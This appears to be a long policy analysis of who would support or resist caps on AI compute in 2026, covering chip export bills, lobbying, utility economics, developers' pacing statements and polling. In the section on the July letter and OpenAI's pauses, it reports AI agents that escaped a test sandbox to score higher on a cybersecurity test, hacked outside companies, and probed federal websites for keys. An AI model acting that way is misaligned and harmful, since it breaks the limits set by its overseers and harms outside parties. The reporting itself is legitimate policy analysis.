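The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where advanced AI chips are, to stop them from being smuggled to China. The check could be an inspection, a statement from a company or a signal from the chip. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia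 Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, an industry group's claim that a compute cap is infeasible would also deserve little weight.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export measures to this year's defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One was the Chip Security Act, and the others would give Congress more oversight of chip exports and restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. In August Nvidia formed a political action committee, which can donate to candidates (Lee, 2026, *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying*). In September Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China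 Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, led a $10 million campaign to sell more chips to China and spoke with government officials several times a day. The $10 million figure is hard to check because lobbying disclosures don't break down spending by issue.

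Nvidia may still fail to stop the bills. A national security scandal involving its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave them new momentum in November. In early December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

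These fights are good evidence that Nvidia resists limits on its sales. It has lobbied hard to sell data-center computing chips in China, even though its forecast for the current quarter assumes no revenue from them there. A limit on total compute would threaten sales Nvidia already has, so it would presumably fight that at least as hard. The fights are only indirect evidence of how it would respond to a training cap, which would leave it free to sell to the same customers as before.

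### Cloud providers with and without their own models

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX rent out computing capacity and also develop AI models, so a training cap would affect them both as developers and as owners of chips. Companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Oracle mainly rent out capacity.

Google has the most mixed interests. It could lose from a training cap because it develops its own models. It also rents out computing power and already owns a great many chips, so it could gain from a limit on total compute. But Google designs its own AI chips, and the same limit would prevent it from installing as many new ones as it wanted. For Amazon and Microsoft, the cloud business matters more than their own models. Anthropic's minimum payments would protect part of that business for years, even if a cap left Anthropic needing less of the capacity.

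Companies that mainly rent out chips have no frontier model to protect, but many have borrowed heavily to buy their equipment, which greatly increases what they could lose or gain. Suppose two cloud providers each own chips and buildings worth $20 billion. One paid with its own money, and the other borrowed $16 billion. Assume the equipment's value changes by the same percentage as rents did in the chip example.

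| Change in the equipment's value | Effect on the owners with no debt | Effect on the owners with $16 billion of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 13% (training cap) | Lose 13% of their stake | Lose 65% of their stake |
| Falls 25% (training cap, demand less responsive) | Lose 25% | Lose everything, and the company owes $1 billion more than it owns |
| Rises 17% (limit on total compute) | Gain 17% | Gain 85% |

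The indebted company is therefore likely to fight a training cap harder, and could welcome a limit on total compute more. One complication is that investors often lend to such companies and buy their shares because they expect them to grow, and a limit on total compute would stop much of that growth. A company that had ordered chips it could no longer install might lose more on its plans than it gained on the equipment it already had.

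A cloud provider with a ten-year contract at a fixed rent is safe from a fall in market rents as long as its tenant keeps paying. But a cap could endanger those payments if the tenant is a developer whose income depends on training ever-larger models. A large company with plenty of cash can wait for rents to recover and perhaps buy equipment cheaply from indebted competitors.

The known lobbying by companies that mainly rent out chips is about construction and power. Nebius hired BGR Group to lobby the White House on data-center policy in late 2025, and Oracle lobbied on electricity generation for AI data centers, according to Larreal, Dayak and Lozada in *Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress, Trump*.

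### Why electric utilities want to build

Most American electricity customers can't choose who delivers their power, so state regulators decide how much an investor-owned utility may charge. The usual formula is

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + *r* × *B*,

where *B* is the money invested in power plants and wires that the utility has not yet recovered, and *r* is the rate of return that regulators allow. A utility normally earns no profit on fuel or on power it buys from others, because it passes those costs on to customers. It earns its profit on *B*, so the surest way to increase its profit is to build more.

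Suppose a utility builds a $2 billion gas plant and its shareholders provide half the money. If regulators allow a 10% return on the shareholders' half, the plant adds about $100 million to profit in its first year. This gives the utility an incentive to build only if regulators allow a higher return than shareholders demand. If shareholders would have accepted 8%, they get an extra $20 million a year. In 1962, the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described how such a gap leads regulated companies to invest too much.

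Data centers give utilities their best reason to build in decades. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory, estimated in December 2024 that data centers used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The forecast is almost two years old, and its range is wide because nobody knows how many planned data centers companies will build. A developer may ask several utilities to power the same project, and each utility may count it. Official figures are also limited. The US Energy Information Administration has only recently started to collect some statistics on data centers' energy use, according to *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* (Cama, 2026).

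Utilities would have little reason to oppose a cap on training if companies moved their chips from training models to running them, because electricity demand might hardly change. A limit on total compute would be much worse for utilities, because it would remove the need for many new power plants.

### Who pays for a plant nobody needs

A utility is partly protected if a data center closes. If regulators accept that building the plant was reasonable at the time, they usually let the utility recover the cost from its remaining customers.

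Suppose the $2 billion plant should last 40 years, but the data center it serves closes after five. The utility still has $1.75 billion to recover. Depreciation is $50 million a year. If lenders provided half the money at 5% interest and shareholders earn 10%, the return on the unrecovered investment adds another $131 million in the following year. Unless the utility finds another buyer for the power, a million households would each pay about $181 that year, or $15 a month, while shareholders would keep earning their return. Shareholders do carry some risk, because regulators can refuse to let a utility charge for a plant that nobody uses. Requiring a data center to pay a minimum bill for many years, whether it uses the power or not, can reduce that risk.

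President Trump announced a political answer to this problem, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in his State of the Union address in February 2026. Seven companies signed it in March: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. David Sacks says in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* that they agreed to pay for all the new power generation their data centers require. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, welcomed the pledge, as did the large utilities Southern Company and Entergy. Hundreds of companies had signed by July, but Cama describes the pledge as nonbinding, so a regulator could not safely count on it if a company stopped paying for power it no longer needed.

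To the extent that companies keep the pledge, it moves the cost of unused plants from households to developers, which gives developers more to lose from a limit on compute. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that xAI would develop 1.2 gigawatts of power as the main source for its supercomputer. A power plant is easier to put to another use than a building full of old chips. If a cap left such a plant underused, its owner could recover some of the cost by selling electricity to the grid.

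The pledge could also take business from utilities. A utility would earn a return if it built a power plant and charged xAI for it, but it earns nothing on a plant that xAI builds for itself. Utilities and developers both want data centers built quickly, but they have reasons to disagree about who should own the power supply.

### The lobbying surge of 2026

More than 200 companies, associations and advocacy groups reported lobbying the federal government on data centers between April and June 2026, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier, according to Cama. About three dozen lobbied on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would direct states to consider rules to stop data centers from raising other customers' bills. More than a dozen lobbied on a bill to make new data centers build their own power supply. Many also mentioned a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria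 Ocasio-Cortez for a national moratorium on new data centers.

The count includes supporters of stricter rules, such as the Sierra Club, so it measures interest in the subject rather than opposition to limits. But most of the large sums come from industry. Meta spent more on lobbying than any other big technology company in the third quarter, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. These figures, from Gold, Cama, and Larreal and colleagues, are total federal lobbying costs for selected organizations.

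| Organization | Quarter | Spending on all issues |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million |
| Pacific Gas and Electric | April–June 2026 | $3.5 million |
| Southern Company | April–June 2026 | $3.2 million |
| Amazon | October–December 2025 | More than $4 million |
| Edison Electric Institute | October–December 2025 | $2.33 million |
| Oracle | October–December 2025 | More than $2 million |
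| OpenAI | October–December 2025 | More than $1 million |
| Data Center Coalition | October–December 2025 | More than $500,000 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government. Since the start of 2024 they have spent about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026. These totals combine companies with different aims, and POGO notes that some favor more oversight.

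The three companies' $7.5 million is less than 0.01% of Nvidia's revenue for about the same months. They could easily spend far more if Congress considered a limit on compute, so their current spending is a poor guide to how hard they would fight one.

The suppliers' behavior on specific bills is more informative. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, opposed the Ratepayer Protection Act after lawmakers narrowed it to cover data centers but not other large electricity users. In Ohio, companies and other groups hired hundreds of lobbyists to influence data-center legislation (Tobias and Zuckerman, 2026, *Ohio data center legislation drew hordes of lobbyists*). The main bill, which would have halved a tax break for data centers and set new environmental and electricity standards, stalled in the summer. Lobbying may not have been the only cause, but the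 case suggests that even a bill that wouldn't stop construction can meet heavy resistance.

### Builders, lenders and host communities

Construction unions depend on new building even more than utilities do, because a finished data center employs few of their members. Some of these unions lobbied on data centers in the spring. Sacks has argued that a ban on new data centers would halt a construction boom that is raising blue-collar wages. Unions would have strong reasons to oppose a limit on total compute, but a training cap would matter to them only if it led developers to cancel projects.

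If rents rise, a cloud provider keeps the extra profit and its lender still gets only interest. If rents fall far enough, the provider defaults and the lender loses money. Lenders could therefore lose a lot from a training cap but would gain little from a limit on total compute, apart from safer collateral.

Under a limit on total compute, a town that already has a data center would keep the tax revenue from it, but a town still negotiating for one might not get it. Many residents don't want data centers in their towns.

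### Which suppliers would resist hardest

Chipmakers would be the strongest opponents of a limit on total compute. Nearly all of Nvidia's revenue comes from sales that the limit would reduce, and it has no large stock of chips to rent out. Utilities and construction unions would probably oppose the limit too. The unions have few national resources compared with Nvidia, but they have members, and utilities have customers, in almost every congressional district. Cloud providers would be divided, depending on how much equipment they already had and how much they had ordered.

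Among suppliers, indebted cloud providers whose contracts expire soon, and their lenders, would probably resist a training cap most strongly. Nvidia would also have reason to resist if it expected orders to fall. Utilities might not get involved unless they thought the cap would lead to a limit on data centers.

| Design feature | Suppliers who would like it | Suppliers who would not |
|---|---|---|
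| Limits training but not total compute | Utilities, unions | Indebted cloud providers |
| Limits total compute but exempts installed chips | Owners of many chips | Chipmakers, utilities, unions |
| Lets owners replace old chips with better ones | Chipmakers | Owners of older chips |
| Gives free permits to current owners | Large cloud providers | Newer cloud providers |
| Uses chips' location to enforce the limit | Few, though it costs utilities nothing | Chipmakers |
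| Starts after several years' notice | Anyone with firm orders | Hardly anyone |

The rule on replacing chips could matter a great deal to Nvidia. A limit on the number of chips would let owners keep buying faster ones every year. If the limit were on total computing power, each faster chip would use up more of the allowance, and an owner might have to retire two old chips to install one new one. A government that wanted to limit compute would need to count computing power, although chipmakers would prefer that it count chips.

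Cloud providers would lose most of their reason to support a limit on total compute if the government auctioned permits for new compute and also charged for the chips they already had. If it charged only for new chips, existing owners would still collect higher rents and could become the limit's most reliable defenders within the industry.

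## What the leading developers have said, funded and done

In the second half of 2026 the leading developers called several times for AI to advance more slowly, and OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own work for a few weeks. They asked for outside evaluators, waiting periods and limits on what AI systems can do. None asked for a limit on compute growth, and their spending on data centers kept rising.

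### The July letter

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," explaining that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The letter does not mention compute.

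They also did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People could therefore sign whether they thought a slowdown was urgent or only conceivable, which thezvi thinks is one reason so many did.

The programmer akrolsmir saved a copy of the list of signatories on the day of publication (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The other 18 worked elsewhere, including at Microsoft and Amazon. According to a count that thezvi reprinted, which took company sizes from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. The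 total number of signatories later reached 1,386.

Anthropic's high share fits both accounts of the companies' motives. Its employees own stock in a company that was then winning the race, and an own-base cap would have protected that lead. But people who worry about AI are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and Amodei says many joined because of its safety practices. Whatever their motives, employees of any company gave up very little by signing a request for tools.

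The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Amodei was the only chief executive of a leading developer among the first 20 names listed. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, a smaller AI company, added that a slowdown would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offered to help the government develop ways to do it. Anthropic said its research on AI systems that improve their successors pointed to the same need. The one conspicuous absence thezvi noted was SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI.

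### Amodei's essay and three quick replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

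He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought that slowing down could give developers an extra year or two "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." This is close to the contest model's argument that rivals who all hold back keep their relative positions. He was therefore not asking Anthropic to fall behind. This doesn't prove that he wanted to save money, since anyone trying to persuade competitors to slow down would tell them it need not hurt. He also wrote that democracies could slow down only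 by as much as American companies were ahead of Chinese ones.

Three rivals replied within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed that the frontier needs pacing and, in a message quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), promised independent evaluators the same access. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. According to Parekh, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not.

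None of the three named a limit, so apart from Altman's promise about evaluators they committed themselves to nothing. But Altman also said that day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Given OpenAI's losses, postponing a share sale was a bigger sacrifice than the promise about evaluators. The delay also let OpenAI avoid publishing those losses in a prospectus while Anthropic was doing better, so safety may not have been the only reason for it.

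Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered his own AI company earlier that month. A pause would have given his company time to catch up with OpenAI, although he had also been warning about AI for years.

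### Sacks's challenge and OpenAI's pauses

Late that night David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture."

OpenAI had already stopped some training by then. According to Axios, Altman said in July that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause. On August 18, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered only part of the company's training (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). Axios reported in August that it lasted two weeks and affected some reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

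OpenAI paused again in September, after finding that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. Some had found developer keys for Department of Education data, and others had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission without being instructed to. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company promised to resume only when confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. OpenAI later wrote, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

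The September pause met part of Sacks's challenge. It began eight days after his post, and OpenAI didn't make it conditional on an antitrust exemption or on what its rivals did. But Sacks had asked for a slowdown that nothing had forced, and both pauses followed failures at OpenAI itself. A company whose agents had just misbehaved on government websites would have legal and political reasons to stop, even if it didn't want to slow the field.

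Both pauses were also short compared with the delay a growth cap would cause. On the current trend, the largest training runs grow by a factor of 1.6 in about three and a half months. Under a cap of 1.6 times a year, the same growth would take a full year, so a company would be about eight and a half months behind the trend after the first year. OpenAI's August and September pauses add up to about 25 days. Even if they delayed every later model by that long, which is unlikely because they stopped only some training, the first year of the cap would cause about ten times as much delay.

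### The statements of November 30

The companies made further statements on November 30, four years after the release of ChatGPT. VandeHei and Allen (2026) collected them two days later in *AI leaders beg*.

Amodei wanted Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and said the government should be able to block training or releases. His last principle, as Parekh summarizes it, would bar models from passing set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable."

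In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved.

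The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That is too dismissive, since Altman and Brockman also want companies to demonstrate safeguards before crossing each threshold. But their ceiling has no number, so it doesn't restrain anyone yet, and it is unclear who would set the number. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the plan as one for AI labs to agree on, but such an agreement would be legally risky without a law behind it.

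Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation."

| Statement | Limit requested | Who would have to obey it | What the limit would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July 28 | None yet, only the means to impose one | Frontier developers in many countries | Left open |
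| Amodei, September 12 | Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Frontier companies in democracies first | Left open, with compute for capabilities research as one possibility |
| Musk, Altman and Hassabis, September 12 | None specified | Nobody | Nothing |
| Amodei, November 30 | A 60- to 90-day wait, and capability thresholds | Companies at or near the frontier | Time and capability |
| Altman and Brockman, November 30 | A ceiling on AI's abilities relative to people's | Developers of superintelligence | Capability, judged by perplexity |
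| Hassabis, November 30 | A pact to keep humans in control | Governments that joined | Nothing specified |
| Suleyman, same week | Regulation in general | Not specified | Nothing specified |

No company in the table asked for a growth cap, and the two most detailed proposals would limit capability instead. A company with large data-center contracts has a reason to prefer a capability limit, because it could keep buying chips and enlarging its training runs as long as its safeguards kept up, and could use the chips to sell inference if they didn't. But somebody who cared only about safety might also prefer a capability limit, because it would restrain progress from better algorithms, which a growth cap would not.

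Sacks answered that Amodei's plan was regulatory capture, because large companies could absorb the fixed costs while businesses with many small custom models could not. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, so the objection does not fit his plan, though it would be fair if Congress later set the threshold too low.

Amodei also rejected two legal protections that an AI company might be expected to want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that obeying AI laws should not protect a company from liability for harm, and that states should remain free to go beyond federal safety rules in most areas. Erickson's column had accused him of avoiding the subject of liability because it would cost Anthropic money, but he has now addressed it.

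### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei announced several voluntary measures in the same essay. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security research immediately.

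No law required Anthropic to make these changes, and Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the training delay. The changes come closer than OpenAI's pauses to what Sacks had asked for. Parekh reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from training and inference teams to safety work, and that more than 100 others, including some of the company's most senior capability researchers, were following them. Reassigning these people is probably a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than the 14-day wait, because they are scarce and its rivals would gladly hire them.

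The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants Congress to require. If Anthropic trained a model that advanced the frontier every 120 days, its capability researchers would be without their newest model 12% of the time under the company's rule, and between half and three quarters of the time under the proposed law. One would expect this gap equally from a company that thinks a longer wait is right but won't accept it alone and from one that doubts the law will pass.

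In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days close to worthless. He wants AI companies to stop altogether, and compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour. Häggström assumes runaway self-improvement might take six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, less than a single wait at the upper end of Amodei's proposed range.

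The six-week delay matters more in a close race, and Amodei noted that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead in September, the delay would halve it.

Anthropic may recover some of the cost, though. Kumar and Manning assume that the industry devotes 40% of its computing spending to its largest training runs. If that share held for Anthropic's $9.9 billion third-quarter computing bill, six weeks of that training capacity would be worth about $1.8 billion. A company that was buying extra compute at high short-term prices could use those chips to serve customers instead. The pause in releases has no similar benefit, because it postpones sales of the new models.

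The company's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, at $98.85, which added roughly $130 billion to its value. Investors may have thought a slowdown would save money or protect Anthropic's position, as one would expect under either the contest or the capture argument. But the price had fallen below $83 only a week earlier, so much of the gain could have been an ordinary recovery, and one morning's trading isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

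Anthropic kept adding to its data-center contracts. Its disclosed commitments rose by $5.5 billion in one week in early November, two months after Amodei first called for slower progress. The purchases didn't contradict that call, since he never said slower progress meant buying fewer chips, but they gave Anthropic more to lose each month from a cap on training.

### Bills, lobbying and election money

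Developers have to take clearer positions on a specific bill than in an essay. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of very large models to have safety plans. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic criticized the first version, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it, although it would have covered his own company. His support is fairly good evidence that he was concerned about safety, but his company was behind OpenAI at the time and might have welcomed requirements that also applied to OpenAI.

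Anthropic later supported California's SB 53, and Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI. He now supports the Chip Security Act and two other bills, MATCH and AI Overwatch, that would tighten controls on technology exports to China. These bills, like the export controls Anthropic had already requested, are consistent with both the capture argument and his stated security concerns.

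Lobbying reports are less useful because companies have to report the subjects they lobby on but not which side they take. Election spending is easier to interpret because the groups doing the spending say what they want. By early 2026, developers and their executives were funding both sides of the argument over AI regulation.

| Group | Main money from AI developers or their executives | Early commitments | General aim |
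|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Greg Brockman and his wife, personally | More than $100 million from all donors | One national framework in place of separate state laws |
| Meta's own committees | Meta | About $65 million | State politicians friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million | Candidates who support AI safeguards |

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz was another of its main backers. Brockman donated his own money, so his donations are evidence about him and not directly about OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta gave company money, so their boards and chief executives are responsible for it.

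On these early figures, groups that wanted lighter or more uniform regulation had more than eight times as much money as the group Anthropic funded. If Anthropic wanted regulation mainly to shut out competitors, the other companies that would supposedly benefit were giving it very little help. Most of the industry's election money went to people who wanted fewer rules, as the policy experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues in 2024 would have expected.

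Brockman's record is harder to reconcile with the November memo. He signed a call for limits on superintelligence after helping to fund a campaign against state AI regulation. The two positions are compatible if he thinks only the federal government should regulate frontier AI. But a donor who wanted binding limits soon would probably not have funded that campaign.

Parekh called the November elections a Democratic "blue wave." A national swing of that size decides many races regardless of what an AI group spends, so a list of winning candidates would be weak evidence of what the money achieved. Congress passed no new AI safety law in the eleven weeks between Amodei's two essays. That suited opponents of regulation, but they had help from a president who had said the United States would not be "putting on brakes."

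### Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

The other four companies have supported a slowdown less than OpenAI and Anthropic, and in different ways.

Hassabis has twice endorsed the general direction, either on Google's behalf or his own, but has been careful to leave the design to governments. Several of his laboratory's leaders signed the July letter. Google can be relaxed about who wins because it sells computing capacity to Anthropic while developing its own models.

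At Microsoft, Nadella and Suleyman have spoken in favor of slower or regulated development, but hardly any employees signed the letter. The company supported the July letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Its cloud business would benefit from those models, which is enough to explain its support.

Meta's chief scientist and its director of alignment signed the July letter, but the company funded committees to elect politicians friendly to AI. VandeHei and Allen include no statement from Meta in their account of November 30. Of the six companies, Meta most clearly acted as the investment argument predicts.

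SpaceX's position is the most puzzling. Musk praised Amodei's essay within an hour, but his AI employees did not sign the July letter, and he had no part in the November statements. A common limit might help SpaceX catch up with its rivals, but it could also cost Musk the rent Anthropic pays him.

Six companies agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported on December 3. They are Nvidia and five of the six developers, all except Microsoft. Outside auditors may make training safer, but neither commitment requires a company to train less.

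### Which motives fit the record

The companies could be acting to entrench themselves against competitors, to escape a costly race, to protect their investments, or out of sincere concern about what AI might do. A company protecting its investments might speak favorably about pacing, and even offer mild rules to prevent harsher ones, but resist anything that would leave its data centers underused.

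A desire to entrench their lead explains the companies' record least well. They have not asked for the own-base cap that would protect them most, and Anthropic's proposals exempt developers that are still catching up. A desire to protect their investments best explains why nobody has asked for a compute limit, but sincere concern better explains why Anthropic would delay a model and a release without an incident prompting it. Competitive pressure is also needed to explain why Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait while recommending at least 60 days.

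An asterisk marks observations that fit more than one account about equally well.

| Observation | Account it favors | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| No leading developer asks for a cap on compute growth | Protection of investments | Capability limits may also seem safer |
| Companies ask for rules that bind all their rivals* | Escape from a race, or sincere concern | Entrenchment would also require government help |
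| Anthropic would regulate only companies at or near the frontier | Sincere concern | Congress could set a lower threshold |
| Anthropic rejects protection from liability | Sincere concern | Easy to say before Congress drafts a bill |
| Anthropic supports export controls on China* | Entrenchment, or sincere concern | The same rules serve both aims |
| OpenAI pauses training twice* | Sincere concern, or protection of investments | Both pauses followed its own failures |
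| Anthropic delays pretraining and a release | Sincere concern | Chips freed from training can serve customers |
| Anthropic waits 14 days but recommends 60 to 90* | Escape from a race, or sincere concern | Also fits a company that expects no law |
| Data-center commitments keep growing* | Protection of investments, or a race nobody can leave alone | Companies signed many contracts before the pacing debate |
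| Meta funds committees that favor the AI industry | Protection of investments | Some of its senior scientists want the option to slow down |
| Brockman funds Leading the Future and later calls for limits | Protection of investments | The money was his own, and he may prefer federal rules |
| Musk supports limits when his company is behind* | Escape from a race, or sincere concern | A common limit would also help him catch up |

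## The groups outside the industry that want limits

No leading developer has asked for a growth cap, so most of the pressure for one would have to come from outside the industry. In 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and voters opposed data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on them. But few of the groups behind this opposition have asked for a limit on training compute, and most of their demands would not restrict the largest training runs.

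### What pollsters have asked

The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 American adults on September 24–28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing "too fast," 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow." Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast," as did 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten adults also said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important aim for the government.

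People who think AI is moving too fast may want different policies. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies on June 10–11. A temporary ban beat no rules by 63% to 17%, but mandatory safety standards beat a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. The institute favors regulation, so the exact margins deserve some caution. Still, much of the apparent support for a ban seems to come from people who would be satisfied with safety standards.

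Neither poll mentioned computing power in its question about speed or bans. A growth cap is milder than a ban and stricter than most safety standards, so these answers can't show how many people would support a cap. A pollster who asked about a cap directly would have to explain training compute, and the explanation could easily determine the result.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* surveyed 1,741 registered voters on February 5–18 and found that they generally preferred safety rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, the usual objection to an American limit. Democrats and Republicans disagree more about working with other countries, which a cap on Chinese developers would require. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reports a poll of 1,002 registered voters on May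 15–18 in which six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries and six in ten Republicans wanted the US to act independently.

None of this shows how much voters care. AP-NORC had people rate each aim of AI policy separately, so a person could call all of them very important. A better test would have people rank AI against prices, health care and immigration, or say what would change their vote.

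The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 people each, which asked whether people would support or oppose new data centers in their area. Opposition rose from 49% in February–March to 61% in June–July. Strong opposition accounted for the whole increase, going from 31% to 44%. The center found that views on regulating AI hardly changed over the same months, so the growing opposition to data centers had little effect on what people thought the government should do about AI itself.

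### What the data-center moratoria restrict

More than 300 local governments have adopted moratoria, or temporary stops, on new data centers, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). They passed 173 in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025. Many don't last long. The dataset *Moratorium Nation* (2026) listed 222 local moratoria in April, of which 148 were in force, 24 were pending, and 50 had ended or been replaced by other rules. But the dataset also counts moratoria on solar and wind farms, batteries and cryptocurrency mining.

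State legislators have proposed far more data center moratoria than they have enacted. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* counts ten bills in six states, Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* counts 14 states with proposals, and McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* counts at least 15 by August. The three counts probably use different dates and definitions. The legislatures of Maine and New York each passed a moratorium, but neither governor signed it. Governors and state agencies have imposed the main statewide restrictions.

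| State | What happened in 2026 | What the state restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | The governor vetoed a moratorium in April | Nothing |
| New York | The legislature voted to stop permits above 20 megawatts; the governor issued a narrower order in July | Discretionary environmental permits for data centers above 50 megawatts, for one year |
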